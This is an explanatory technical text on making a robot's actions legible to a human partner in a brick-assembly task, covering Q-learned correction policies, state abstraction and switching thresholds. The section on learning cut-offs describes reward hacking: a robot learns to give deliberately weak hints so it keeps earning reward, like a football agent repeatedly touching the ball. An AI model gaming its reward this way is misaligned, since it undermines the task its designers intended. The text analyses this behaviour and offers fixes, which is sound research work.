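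In a follow-up, 90 people saw the first half of a movement and then guessed the goal. Confidence and accuracy were higher with a cap of 40 than with either the direct path or a cap of 320, and people who saw the widest swing believed more strongly that the dot was heading for neither goal. The value of 40 applies only to that scene and that measure of cost, but the same procedure should work elsewhere. A designer would loosen the cap step by step, show people half of each movement, and stop when their confidence no longer rises. Dragan and Srinivasa also suggest adjusting the cap to the scene, with more freedom where the efficient path is ambiguous.

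On the bench, the designer can decide how much weight to give clarity by estimating the cost of a mistake. Fetching the blue brick costs 1 point more than fetching the near red one, but it lowers the probability that the person expects a wrong pattern by 0.20, from 0.83 to 0.63. If a wrong expectation led to exactly one wrong brick, the longer reach would be worthwhile when removing that brick cost more than about 5 points. The true threshold could be higher, because a mistaken person may still lay a red brick that fits A, or lower, because a correction can prevent several later errors.

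With only A and B on the list, the same calculation gives a drop of 0.45, so the reach seems worthwhile if the penalty for a mistake is more than 2.2 points. If the penalty is between 2.2 and 5 points, a robot that leaves out C would fetch the blue brick when it should not, and the person would be more likely to start building C than A.

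## Learning a policy for each misconception and switching between them

A legibility reward scores one brick at a time, but the robot has to complete a whole plate while the person also adds bricks. The ideal policy would maximize the total legibility reward over the task, whatever the robot came to believe about the person. Finding that policy requires solving the hidden-goal MDP, which Zhu and colleagues avoid because of the PSPACE-completeness result. Instead, they learn a separate policy for correcting each misconception, assuming that the person holds that misconception throughout the task. During the task, the robot chooses among these policies based on its belief about the person.

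### The procedure

With A as the true goal, the robot prepares by going through these steps twice, once for B and once for C.

1. Assume that the person expects this wrong goal throughout. Nothing is hidden any more, so the problem becomes an ordinary MDP.
2. Make a table with one entry for every combination of plate and action, and set the entries to zero.
3. Start an episode from some plate.
4. Choose an action, usually the one with the highest entry so far but sometimes another, so that every entry gets tested.
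5. Score the action with the legibility reward, counting only A and this wrong goal.
6. Let a simulated person reply with a brick, chosen as someone who expects the wrong goal would choose it.
7. Update the entry for the action. Return to step 4, unless the plate shows A or the probability of A has passed the learning cut-off. In that case, return to step 3.
8. When the entries have settled, store the policy that takes the action with the highest entry for each plate.

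At the bench, the robot then repeats a shorter loop.

1. If the probability of A in the robot's belief has reached the switching threshold, take the efficient action.
2. Otherwise, find the most probable wrong goal and take the action that its stored policy recommends.
3. Watch the person's reply, update the belief and return to step 1.

The comparison in step 2 leaves out A. Suppose the robot's belief is 0.39 for A, 0.42 for B and 0.20 for C, as it was after the person laid a far red brick in the earlier example. The robot follows the policy for B and fetches the blue brick. It would do the same with 0.45 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.25 for C, as long as 0.45 was below the threshold. Zhu and colleagues' conference slides give a simpler rule, under which the robot works efficiently whenever A is the most probable goal, so in the second case it would lay the nearest brick.

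### How the table learns

The update in step 7 is Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, give the rule as

Q(x, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(x, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(x′, a′))

x is the plate before the robot's move, a is the action and r is the reward. x′ is the plate after the person's reply, and the maximum is over every action a′ the robot could take next. The learning rate α sets how much one experience changes the entry, and γ discounts later rewards. Each entry estimates the total reward the robot will collect if it takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards.

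Suppose the robot is learning to correct B, with α at 0.5, γ at 0.9 and an episode that ends when the robot lays the blue brick. As before, the inertia coefficient is 0.6, so the near red brick scores −0.29 and the blue brick 0.60. In the first episode, the robot lays a near red brick and then the blue one. The entry for the red brick becomes −0.15, and the entry for laying the blue brick after it becomes 0.30. When the robot repeats these moves in the next episode, the update for the red brick includes 0.9 × 0.30, because the move that follows it now has a positive entry. This raises the red brick's entry to −0.09, and after many episodes it settles at 0.25. The entry for laying the blue brick first settles at 0.60, which is higher, so the finished policy starts with blue.

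Watkins and Dayan proved that the entries converge to the correct values with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded, the learner keeps trying every action in every state, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Their proof also requires a separate table entry for each state-action pair, because Q-learning may not converge correctly with other representations.

Q-learning requires trying every action in every state many times, which would exhaust a real person. The robot can practice with a simulated person instead, but it can then learn only what follows from the designer's assumptions about people. Q-learning is intended for agents that don't know the rewards or transition probabilities in advance. Here the designer has specified both, so dynamic programming could compute the same table of Q-values without trial and error.

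### A fixed mind that might still change

Steps 5 and 6 contradict each other. The simulated person expects B in every round, whatever the robot does, but the reward depends on how likely the robot's brick is to make them expect A. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that in the reward the person "will virtually change its mind".

The method needs this contradiction. If the reward also treated the person's mind as fixed, the probability of B would be 1 after every action, so every brick would get the same score and the robot would have nothing to learn. If the simulated person could change their mind, the goal they expect would again be a hidden variable, and the robot would again have to plan over beliefs. Because the simulation keeps the person's mind fixed and only the reward lets it change, each table needs to cover only the plates.

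The simulated person keeps building B after seeing the blue brick, so the robot also sees many plates on which its hint has failed and learns what to do there. It would rarely have seen such plates if it had trained with people who always understood at once.

The robot can't learn that being understood has lasting benefits. The table below compares the total reward over both moves for two orders of laying the same two bricks. The comparison uses the same settings as before, no learning cut-off and no evidence from the person's reply.

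| Order of bricks | Person always expects B | Person can change their mind |
|---|---|---|
| Blue, then near red | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Near red, then blue | 0.25 | 0.31 |

If the person can change their mind, they will probably expect the right goal after seeing the blue brick, and inertia then helps keep them expecting it when the robot lays the red one. Laying the blue brick first is therefore worth 0.31 more than laying it second. If the person's mind is fixed, the advantage is only 0.09, because they expect B again before the next move, and laying the blue brick first helps only because later rewards are discounted.

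The blue brick ranks first in both columns, so the shortcut does no harm here. It could do harm if a slightly clearer brick became available one move later, because a robot that undervalues early clarity would be too willing to wait. The fixed-mind policy also does not account for the help a corrected person gives by laying bricks that belong to A.

Planning with the observer's changing belief avoids this error but is harder to compute. Lepers and colleagues plan this way for a maze agent. They report that their solver had more trouble finding a policy that reached the goal when the observer was already strongly convinced, because the remaining rewards were very small.

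Keeping the simulated person's mind fixed also encourages the pointless loops described earlier, because the robot can surprise that person with the blue brick again and again. Ending the episode once A is probable enough leaves the robot little opportunity to do this.

### Why one policy is not enough

The blue brick v scores best in the table for B, because B has a yellow corner. In the table for C, v scores only −0.29, because C also has a blue corner. The far red brick u scores 0.60 there instead, because C lacks that half of the red row. So v corrects a person who expects B, and u corrects one who expects C. But as the scores with all three patterns showed, v can also lead the person to expect C, and u can lead them to expect B.

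A single policy trained equally on both misconceptions would give u and v the same average score, 0.15, so it would have to choose between them arbitrarily. Half the time, a person who expects B would see the far red brick first, which fits what they already think.

On this small plate, the mistake would add about one round, since the robot needs to lay both bricks anyway. Separate policies save more rounds when each correction takes several moves. If the person has already put a yellow brick in the corner, correcting B means removing it and then fetching the blue one, while correcting C may mean taking off green bricks at the other end of the plate.

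### Counting bricks instead of tracking them

The table needs an entry for every plate the robot might encounter, and the number of plates roughly doubles with each extra brick. Zhu and colleagues shrink the table by treating bricks as interchangeable when they play the same part in the task. They describe a task as a set of components, each an object in its correct position, such as a blue brick in the corner. They group components that belong to exactly the same tasks, and the robot records only how many components of each group are in place. It also records the number of errors, which are objects in positions where they fit none of the tasks.

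To apply this to the bench, suppose the red row has eight bricks and C has four green bricks elsewhere on the plate. Each pattern then has nine bricks, and the 14 possible components form five groups.

| Group | Belongs to | Components | Possible counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near red | A, B and C | 4 | 0 to 4 |
| Far red | A and B | 4 | 0 to 4 |
| Blue corner | A and C | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Yellow corner | B | 1 | 0 or 1 |
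| Green | C | 4 | 0 to 4 |

A plate with two near red bricks, one far red brick and a yellow corner becomes the list 2, 1, 0, 1, 0, with an error count of 0. Twenty-four plates share this description, and the robot treats them alike. The yellow corner is wrong for today's job but does not count as an error, because it belongs to B. This distinction is useful because a yellow brick in the corner, unlike a brick in a random place, shows what the person expects.

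Multiplying the possible counts gives 500 combinations, but only 375 can occur because the blue and yellow bricks use the same corner. If the designer allows for at most two errors, the robot has to learn about 1,125 states. Tracking each component separately would give 12,288 plate configurations, without counting errors.

The set of actions shrinks in the same way. The robot can add or remove a component from any group, and it can make or correct an error, for a total of 12 abstract actions. Each table therefore has at most 13,500 entries.

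The saving was larger in the LEGO experiment. One of the two sets of patterns had 19 components in groups of 7, 4, 4 and 4, and the slides by Zhu and colleagues allow for up to four errors. That makes 5,000 abstract states, compared with 524,288 combinations if each component is tracked as present or absent. Like u and v, every brick in this set fitted at least two goals, so no single brick could identify the true one. With three patterns, the four groups must therefore be one shared by all three and one for each pair. The other set also had bricks that belonged to only one pattern.

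The grouping suits legibility well because it reflects the evidence each brick gives. Laying either of two bricks that belong to the same patterns brings the plate equally close to each of those patterns, so if both take the same effort, the observer model predicts the same inference from either. If one is further away, the abstraction hides a relevant difference, because the effort of a reach affects what the person infers. The robot also needs a rule for choosing a brick within a group. Laying the closest one would be simple but would ignore whatever the arm's movement could convey. Zhu and colleagues leave legible movement within an abstract action to future work.

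They also note that the abstraction works only for tasks that consist of objects in positions. Even some assembly jobs would cause trouble. If the blue brick had to sit on top of one particular red brick, the robot could not tell from the count of red bricks whether that one was in place, and it might try to lay the blue brick on nothing. Watkins and Dayan's guarantee would no longer apply directly, because the counts would leave out something that affects what happens next.

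### Informing the person and informing the robot

Following the policy for the most probable misconception is a version of a common shortcut for POMDPs. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) explains that the robot finds the most likely state and then acts as if it were certain of that state. This takes little computation, but the robot never acts to gather information, because it treats the state as already known.

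Spaan illustrates the failure with a toy problem from Parr and Russell. An agent moves at random into one of two states that look identical. It must then choose between actions b and c, and the state determines which one earns the reward. Taking a third action, a, twice in a row would return the agent to the same state and reveal which one it was in. But doing so changes only the agent's knowledge, so there is no reason to take a under a rule that assumes the agent already knows the state.

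The averaging shortcut that Fern and colleagues use for their assistant fails here too, because it assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after one action. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, a 2022 survey, states that averaging requires much less computation than a full solution but is poorly suited to problems that require deliberate information gathering. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) describes the results of such shortcuts as sometimes catastrophic, and proposes that designers check for actions that these methods wrongly ignore, which they can do without fully solving the problem.

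Zhu and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that the robot needs no special information-gathering actions, because legible actions already inform the person.

This argument has some merit. A robot that doesn't know whether a door is locked can try the handle, or it can turn the key to make sure the door is unlocked. A legible action is like turning the key. If the blue brick convinced everyone who saw it that the job was A, the robot would then know what the person expected, even if it hadn't known before. In the toy problem, by contrast, the agent cannot move itself into the state it would prefer.

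But the blue brick doesn't convince everyone. Suppose the robot is certain that the person expects B, and then lays the blue brick. With all three patterns on the list, the model gives the same probabilities as before, 0.37 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.45 for C. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, has risen from 0 to 1.50 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three goals. The person has received useful evidence, but the robot has become much less certain. So the reply by Zhu and colleagues shows that their robot has a reason to act even when it is unsure, but not that its actions will reduce its own uncertainty. It still depends on the person's next bricks to do that.

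The usual remedy is to reward the robot for becoming less uncertain. In *The Use of Transition Entropy in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Melo and Ribeiro (2005) add a term for reducing uncertainty to the rewards of the underlying MDP, so most of the computation can still happen in advance. On standard test problems, their method did no worse than averaging where averaging was nearly optimal, and it was still nearly optimal where averaging clearly failed.

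Zhu and colleagues cite work of this kind but decide against using it, which seems right for a simple entropy bonus. If the robot lays a nearby red brick instead of the blue one, its uncertainty rises to only 1.33 bits, because the person probably still expects B. A bonus for low entropy would therefore favour the red brick. The bonus is the same whether the robot is sure the person is right or sure the person is wrong, so the robot can easily keep it by leaving a misconception uncorrected. A more suitable bonus would reward only what the robot learns from the person's reply.

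### When two misconceptions are almost equally likely

*Timely Monitoring of Dynamic Sources with Observations from Multiple Wireless Sensors* (2020) points out another weakness of acting on the most likely state. If several states are almost equally likely, the best action for the most likely one may be very bad in the others, and the rule doesn't account for this. The robot at the bench has the same problem when B and C are close together.

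Suppose its belief is 0.20 for A, 0.41 for B and 0.39 for C. The person answers every move with a near red brick, which is equally probable under B and C. The inertia coefficient is still 0.6, and the likelihoods come from the observer model.

| Moment | A | B | C | Robot's next brick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.39 | Blue, to correct B |
| After the blue brick and a near red reply | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.55 | Far red, to correct C |
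| After the far red brick and a near red reply | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.12 | Back to correcting B |

The person has done nothing to distinguish B from C, but the robot has changed its target twice. Each time, it switched because of its own prediction of how its last brick changed the person's beliefs. If the plate had more places like the blue corner, this could go on indefinitely. The probability of A would level off just below 0.49, so with a higher switching threshold the robot would never go back to working efficiently.

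On the actual plate, the alternation is harmless and may even help, because only A fits both bricks and the person may remember the first brick when the second arrives. Switching happens to produce a sensible plan that neither policy contains.

Switching could cause problems if each correction took several turns. Suppose a wheeled robot had the blue bricks at one end of a long bench and the far red ones at the other. If the misconception it targeted changed every time it set off, it could drive back and forth without ever laying either brick. As a simple precaution, the robot could keep its current target until another misconception leads by some margin, or until it has finished the correction it started.

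The robot could also average the tables, as Fern and colleagues do for their assistant. Averaging makes no difference between u and v, because the brick that corrects the more probable misconception still scores highest. It helps when one action corrects both misconceptions. Suppose A also had an orange brick that belonged to no other pattern and was as far away as the blue one. In the table for B, the orange and blue bricks would tie at 0.55, so a robot following that table would have no reason to prefer orange. If the tables for B and C were averaged with equal weights, the orange brick would still score 0.55, but the blue and far red bricks would drop to 0.09.

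Some evidence on this choice comes from robots that help people whose goal is uncertain. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compared averaging with a method that picks one goal at random, according to its probability, and follows the policy for it. Averaging was safer when the best plan for the most likely goal would have made another goal unreachable, because it kept both within reach. But in a problem where the robot inferred the wrong goal, averaging failed, while the random method sometimes helped because it occasionally acted on a less probable goal. Following the most probable misconception has neither advantage, because it doesn't look for actions that serve several goals and never tries a less probable one by chance.

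### How many policies the robot needs

With n possible goals and a true goal that never changes, the robot needs n − 1 legible policies, one for each wrong goal the person might expect. If the true goal changes from day to day, the robot needs a set for each one, or n(n − 1) policies in total. The bench with three patterns needs six policies, while ten patterns would need 90 and 30 would need 870. The policy-legible MDP in *Teammates, Am I Clear?* needs only one policy for each true goal, because it scores an action against all the other goals at once, regardless of which one the person expects.

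A computer can learn ninety tables in advance and in parallel, and tables as small as those for the bench would take up little memory. The size of each table is a more serious limit. If bricks are grouped by the list of goals they belong to, n goals allow up to 2ⁿ − 1 groups, so three patterns allow seven groups and ten allow 1,023. As the number of patterns grows, fewer bricks share exactly the same list. In the worst case, every brick is in its own group, and counting by group doesn't reduce the number of states. A set of patterns with 30 such bricks would have about a billion states, far too many to try every action repeatedly in each one.

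The rule for choosing a policy could fail well before that. If the person is equally likely to hold any of nine misconceptions, the robot has at most a one in nine chance of picking the right one. The policy for that misconception ignores the other eight and may make several of them more likely. The method works best when people make only a few different mistakes and the robot can tell from their first moves which one they are making. Where many wrong patterns share a feature, such as a yellow corner, the designer could treat them as a single misconception, since the blue brick is evidence against all of them.

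## Setting the probability thresholds

The 2017 method has two probability limits that are easy to confuse because both concern the true goal, A. The learning cut-off ends a training episode based on the probability that an observer would assign to A after seeing a single brick. The switching threshold returns the robot to efficient work at the bench based on the robot's belief that the person expects A.

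Zhu and colleagues give no value for either limit and do not report how the robot's behaviour changes with them, so anyone rebuilding the method has to choose both. The only comparable number in their paper, 0.5, is for scoring participants' answers. They count a participant as having settled on the right goal while the participant's slider answer for that goal stays above 0.5.

The cut-off formula is also ambiguous, because it omits the goal the person currently expects, while the reward formula includes it. With only A and B on the list, the blue brick gives A a probability of 0.86 if the cut-off formula is read literally, and 0.80 if the expected goal is included with an inertia coefficient of 0.6. A cut-off of 0.85 would end the episode only under the literal reading.

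Persiani and Hellström point out that the constraints of a task sometimes rule out any sufficiently legible plan, so some cut-offs can't be reached. With a cut-off of 0.9, no brick on the bench would end an episode on either reading, and every episode would run until the plate showed A. A designer can prevent this by calculating the probability of A for each available brick and setting the cut-off below the highest value.

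### How a cut-off can teach the robot to give weak hints

The cut-off stops the robot from repeatedly collecting the reward for a convincing hint. But it also gives the robot an incentive to avoid convincing hints, because passing the cut-off ends the rewards.

With two goals and a penalty weight of 1, the legibility reward is twice the probability of A, minus one. Suppose the cut-off is 0.85, and the robot can choose between a brick that gives A a probability of 0.75 and one that gives it 0.9. The clearer brick gives a reward of 0.8 and ends the episode, while the weaker brick gives 0.5 and lets the episode continue. With later rewards discounted by 0.9, two weaker bricks give a total of 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, which is more than 0.8. If the robot can keep placing weaker bricks forever, the total is 5.0.

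The robot therefore learns to stay just below the cut-off, and this behavior remains in the policy it later uses with a real person. In this example, delaying the clear brick increases the robot's return whenever the discount factor is above 0.375, so a designer cannot expect ordinary discounting to prevent the delay.

Hovering is a case of a familiar problem in reinforcement learning. The textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies reward functions written by language models and notes that bonuses given at every step can favour delaying the end of a task. To detect this, it flags any reward function under which the agent earns a high average reward but rarely succeeds.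 A similar check would work here, since a robot that earns plenty of legibility reward in training but seldom passes the cut-off is probably hovering.

### Ways to make the clear hint worthwhile

The robot hovers because every move after the end of an episode counts as zero reward, as if the person forgot everything they had understood. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) corrects the same distortion for agents that learn from demonstrations by crediting the final state with the rewards that would have followed. If the person would have stayed at 0.9, the robot would have earned 0.8 on every later move, for a discounted total of 0.9 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 7.2. A bonus of 7.2 for passing the cut-off is more than enough, since anything above 4.2 makes the clear brick the better choice. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, calculating the credit with this formula was much less stable than learning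 it. Instability is probably less of a concern for a small table whose rewards the designer already knows.

A penalty for every move can also remove the incentive, and in the example it has to be more than 0.47. But *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes the opposite danger, in which an agent that mostly receives negative rewards hurries to end the episode. Hurrying would be welcome if episodes ended only when the person was convinced. In the 2017 method, episodes also end when the plate shows A, so a robot facing a high penalty per move may learn to finish the plate as fast as possible, as the efficient policy already does.

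*DERAIL* (2020) has a simple test for both biases. An agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out or leave early through a third. In one version every step earns 1 point, so the agent should stay, and in the other every step loses 1 point, so it should leave. A learning program that gets only one version right has a bias towards long or short episodes.

A designer can fix this in the 2017 reward by raising the penalty weight w. As w rises, the reward for a weak hint falls faster than the reward for a clear one, and above 2.75 hovering at 0.75 is no longer worthwhile. For any cut-off p, setting w to p/(1 − p) makes the reward zero at the cut-off. For a cut-off of 0.85, w is about 5.7, which gives the weak hint a reward of −0.67 and the clear one a reward of 0.33. Every move below the cut-off now has a negative reward, so the robot may again have an incentive to rush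 the plate.

Another approach rewards the change in clarity instead of its level. If Φ measures how clear the situation is, the robot receives γΦ(after) − Φ(before) for each move, where γ is the discount factor. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why the robot then gains nothing by moving in loops. The intermediate terms cancel when the discounted rewards are added up, so the total reward for clarity is the same for every policy, provided that Φ is zero at the end of the task.

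This guarantee is too strong for legibility, because an added reward with the same total for every policy cannot make the robot prefer a clear brick to an ambiguous one. The robot will learn whatever the rest of its reward favours. A designer would have to break the rule about the end of the task and let Φ keep the value it has reached for clarity. Apart from a constant that depends on the starting plate, ending at once with a clear hint would then be worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, ending one move later would be worth 0.65, and hovering forever would be worth nothing. The robot's table would also need to record the latest probability of A, because the plate alone does not show it.

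Wang and colleagues mention a one-time bonus to avoid repeated rewards, but warn that it can still change which course of action the agent prefers. Rewarding the robot only when it first passes the cut-off would make it give a sufficiently clear hint as soon as possible, but would also make it indifferent between a probability of 0.86 and one of 0.99. Crediting the end of the episode is the best of these remedies for this purpose, because it keeps the original scale of clarity and makes explicit what the designer believes will happen afterwards. The robot should also receive some credit for finishing the plate, or it will avoid finishing.

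### How many clear bricks a switching threshold requires

The example for the switching threshold uses the person who remembers every brick and starts with probabilities of 0.2 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.1 for C. The plate is now larger and has three places for blue bricks, so the robot can alternate blue bricks with far red ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that the robot uses the observer model's probability for A as its own estimate and learns nothing from the person's replies.

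The five bricks blue, far red, blue, far red and blue raise the probability of A to 0.46, 0.55, 0.81, 0.86 and 0.95 in turn. A threshold of 0.5 therefore requires two clear bricks, 0.8 requires three and 0.9 requires five. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 requires two more long reaches.

These counts depend heavily on the rationality parameter. If it is 2 instead of 1, two clear bricks raise the probability of A to 0.92. If it is 0.5, the robot needs eleven clear bricks to pass 0.9. A threshold copied from another robot therefore means little unless the designer also copies the observer model.

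In the 2017 model, where the person uses only the latest brick, a high threshold may be impossible to reach. After a round, the robot's belief that the person expects A is an average of the chances that people with different expectations would end up expecting A. It therefore can't exceed the highest of those chances, which is the chance that someone who already expects A still expects it afterwards. If the plate favours no pattern, the upper limits are as follows.

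| Inertia coefficient | Highest belief in A after a blue or far red brick | Highest belief in A after a near red brick |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

No reply from the person can raise the belief above these figures. With a coefficient of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.7, the robot would act legibly until the plate was finished, even if the person had expected A all along. With a coefficient of 0.7, the belief could reach the same threshold after a far brick, but the robot's next near brick would always lower it below 0.7 again.

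### Separate thresholds for starting and stopping

The person who remembers every brick causes a milder form of this problem. After the third clear brick, the probability of A is 0.81, so a robot with a threshold of 0.8 goes back to working efficiently and lays a near red brick, which lowers the probability to 0.77. The robot then acts legibly again, and a far red brick raises the probability to 0.83. Two near red bricks lower it to 0.80 and then 0.77, and the robot reaches for a blue one.

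This alternation does little damage on the bench, because each reach starts afresh and the robot gives a reminder only when the model predicts renewed doubt. It would do more damage with the wheeled robot on the long bench, or if the changes of style confused the person.

The usual remedy is to use two thresholds. *When to Act* (Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle, 2026) describes a controller for a wearable device that steadies the movements of people with tremor or ataxia. The device predicts the wearer's next action and starts helping when confidence in that prediction rises above an upper threshold. It stops only when confidence falls below a lower threshold. After starting or stopping, it ignores further changes for a short time.

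The bench robot could likewise stop acting legibly when A reaches 0.8 and start again only when A falls below 0.6. Four near red bricks would take A from 0.81 to 0.65, so the robot could lay all four without interruption. The gap between the thresholds has to be wider than the drop that ordinary efficient bricks cause, but narrow enough that the robot responds if the person starts expecting the wrong pattern again. In this example, the robot continues without acting legibly even when there is a one in three chance that this has happened.

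A waiting time after each change suits the wearable device better than the bench. Gaus and colleagues prefer a missed assist to a mistaken one, because the device can safely follow the wearer's movement, while an unwanted push could make them lose their balance. At the bench, an unnecessary hint results in one long reach, but a missed correction can lead to a wrong brick. If the person lays a yellow brick just after the robot has returned to efficient work, the robot should respond at once.

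A theoretical argument also supports keeping the current mode over a range of conditions. In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) calculate when control should pass between a person and an automatic system if each switch has a cost. The person should keep control until the automatic system would do better by more than both sides' switching costs. The automatic system should keep control until the person would do better by more than the cost of taking over, divided by the probability that the attempt succeeds. Between these two points, whoever has control should keep it.

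Banik and Hovakimyan tested their rule on a simulated drone that had to descend to a set height, with a simulated human operator. The average cost was 40.5 under their rule, 55.3 under a rule with a single threshold on the drone's error, 43.2 with the person in control throughout, and 45.6 with the automatic system in control. They attribute the single-threshold rule's poor result partly to unnecessary changes of control. But that rule changed control only 0.92 times per run on average, compared with 1.8 times for their own, so frequent changes cannot explain the difference. The single-threshold rule also ignored how likely the person was to intervene. The derivation therefore supports separate thresholds better than the simulation does.

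Smoothing the estimate is an alternative to a second threshold. *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control* (2015) reports rapid switching in a system that shares control according to confidence, and reduces it with a filter that responds over 0.08 seconds, slightly faster than a human reflex. A delay this short is harmless in continuous control, but on the bench, smoothing over even two rounds could delay the response to a yellow brick until the person had laid another.

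### Deriving the threshold from the cost of a mistake

Values such as 0.8 and 0.6 are arbitrary until the designer says what a mistake costs. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) provides a simple rule for software agents that work in teams. An agent should send a message if

probability that the teammate does not know × cost of the resulting mistake > cost of the message

In simulated missions, helicopter pilots following this rule did not announce that they had passed a waypoint in clear weather, because their teammates could probably see it and little depended on it. They did announce enemy tanks, even though their teammates had probably seen those too, because a mistake would have been serious. Teams that announced everything sent 10 to 20 times as many messages, and teams that announced very little became stranded.

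The rule assumes that a message always gets through. A brick changes the person's mind only partly, so the bench robot has to replace the probability of not knowing with the gain in the probability of A, as in the earlier calculation for a single blue brick. It should act clearly if

gain in the probability of A × loss from a mistake > extra cost of the clear action

The gain is again the difference between the clear brick and the efficient one. The penalty for the longer reach is still 1 extra point. The five clear bricks compare as follows.

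| Clear brick | A before | A after the clear brick | A after a near red brick instead | The clear brick pays if a mistake costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Blue | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 3.5 |
| 2. Far red | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 6.9 |
| 3. Blue | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 3.3 |
| 4. Far red | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 11.5 |
| 5. Blue | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 8.3 |

A legible reach is worthwhile only for the first blue brick if having to remove a wrong brick carries a penalty of 4 points, but it is worthwhile for all five if the parts are glued and a mistake carries a penalty of 20 points.

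The figures in the last column do not rise steadily, so no single threshold on A reproduces the rule exactly. The third brick is more worthwhile than the second, even though A is already more probable by then. After the first blue brick, the person's remaining doubt is split almost equally between B and C, and a far red brick removes only the part about C. By the third brick, most of the doubt is about B, and a blue brick reduces that doubt directly.

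A robot that looks only one move ahead can also stop choosing clear bricks too early. Suppose the penalty for a mistake is 5 points. The second clear brick is not worthwhile by itself, so the robot would stop with the probability of A at 0.46. But the second and third clear bricks together raise it to 0.81, while two near red bricks would leave it at 0.36. The two clear bricks add a penalty of 2 points, so they are worthwhile if the penalty for a mistake is more than 4.5. A robot that can plan two moves ahead should therefore continue.

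A fixed threshold works better when only A and B are possible, because a blue brick then addresses all of the person's doubt. If the penalty for a mistake is about 5 points, the blue brick stops being worthwhile when the person's probability for A reaches 0.8. The threshold is about 0.9 for a penalty of 10 points and 0.95 for 19. However, the rule has a lower limit. If someone gives A a probability of only 0.05, one blue brick raises it to just 0.24, and reaching for that brick is worthwhile only if the penalty is more than 5 points. With a penalty of 4, a robot that applied the rule one brick at a time would never try to correct a person this sure of the wrong goal.

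Recent systems extend the same comparison to more kinds of action. In *Where Do You Mean?* (2026), each robot in a team compares physical actions, messages, questions and silence by the result it expects for the team, minus a penalty for the action. It asks a question only if the answer could improve its next physical action by more than the penalty for asking. On the bench, the robot would score a clear brick, an efficient brick and waiting for the person's move on the same scale, so it would need no separate switching threshold.

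People seem to make a similar comparison when they decide whether to answer a request or ask for clarification first. In *Act or Clarify?* (2026), the model that best fitted people's choices used expected regret, which combines a person's uncertainty with the loss from a wrong action, and applied a soft threshold to it. Models that used only uncertainty or only loss did worse. The paper also distinguishes mistakes that waste time from mistakes that may be irreversible, such as breaking down the wrong door. A designer who measures both kinds of mistake in points should give a glued brick a much higher loss than a loose one.

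### Counting the goals that remain possible

The j-legible plans described earlier, which leave at most j goals possible, do not use probabilities. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) introduced them with the example of a robot that assembles either chairs or tables. Both need legs, so a robot making a chair should begin with the seat or the back.

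With this cut-off, the designer does not have to guess a prior or a rationality parameter, but every action that does not fit a goal is treated as proof against that goal. One blue and one far red brick are therefore enough for j = 1, but the person who remembers every brick then gives A a probability of only 0.55, because they allow that the robot may have chosen badly. A count is suitable for an observer who trusts the robot to make no wasteful moves. For anyone else, it will stop the clear actions too soon.

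The count also comes from a different setting. Kulkarni and colleagues assume that the observer receives all the observations after the robot has finished, and that some are ambiguous, such as a sensor reading that shows the type of a part but not which part it was. They prove that deciding whether a suitable plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete in general, which is at least as hard as the PSPACE-complete problems mentioned earlier and probably much harder. The difficulty comes from tracking every state the observer considers possible. On the bench, the person sees each brick, so a glance at the list shows which patterns remain.

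### Changing the robot's influence gradually

A robot can change its behavior gradually once its confidence passes a threshold. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, the arm's movement is a weighted mixture of the user's joystick command and the robot's own choice. The user's share stays at its maximum of 0.6 while the robot's confidence in the inferred goal is at or below 0.6. Above that level, the share falls linearly as confidence rises, by an amount that also depends on how close the arm is to the object. Near the object, the user's share is 0.4 at a confidence of 0.8 and 0.2 at complete confidence. If the user lets go of the joystick, the robot takes over entirely.

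With this gradual change, small fluctuations in confidence do little harm. If confidence moves from 0.59 to 0.61, the user's share changes by only 0.01. The bench robot has to choose whole bricks, but it could gradually reduce the weight on legibility in its combined score as its belief in A rises. It would then stop choosing bricks that are slightly clearer but much further away before it stopped choosing bricks that are very clear and only a little further away.

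The 0.6 figure does not carry over to the bench. In shared control, the robot becomes more assertive as it grows more confident about what the user wants, whereas the bench robot stops signalling when it is highly confident that the person expects A.

### When the robot is confident and wrong

Every threshold relies on the robot's probabilities being roughly correct. In the study by Gaus and colleagues, the network's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 0.40 on average, and it was right only 40 per cent of the time. Fitting a correction to data from other people reduced the gap to 0.04 and left accuracy almost unchanged. With such a correction, a threshold implies a minimum accuracy. If confidence above a threshold of 0.8 is wrong by at most 0.04, at least 76 per cent of the actions the robot takes will be right.

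The bench robot's probabilities depend on assumed values for the rationality parameter and the inertia coefficient, so they need the same check. A designer could collect all the moments when the robot gave A a probability of about 0.8 and use the slider answers to see how many participants expected A. If only half did, the robot would be stopping far too early, even though its threshold looked cautious.

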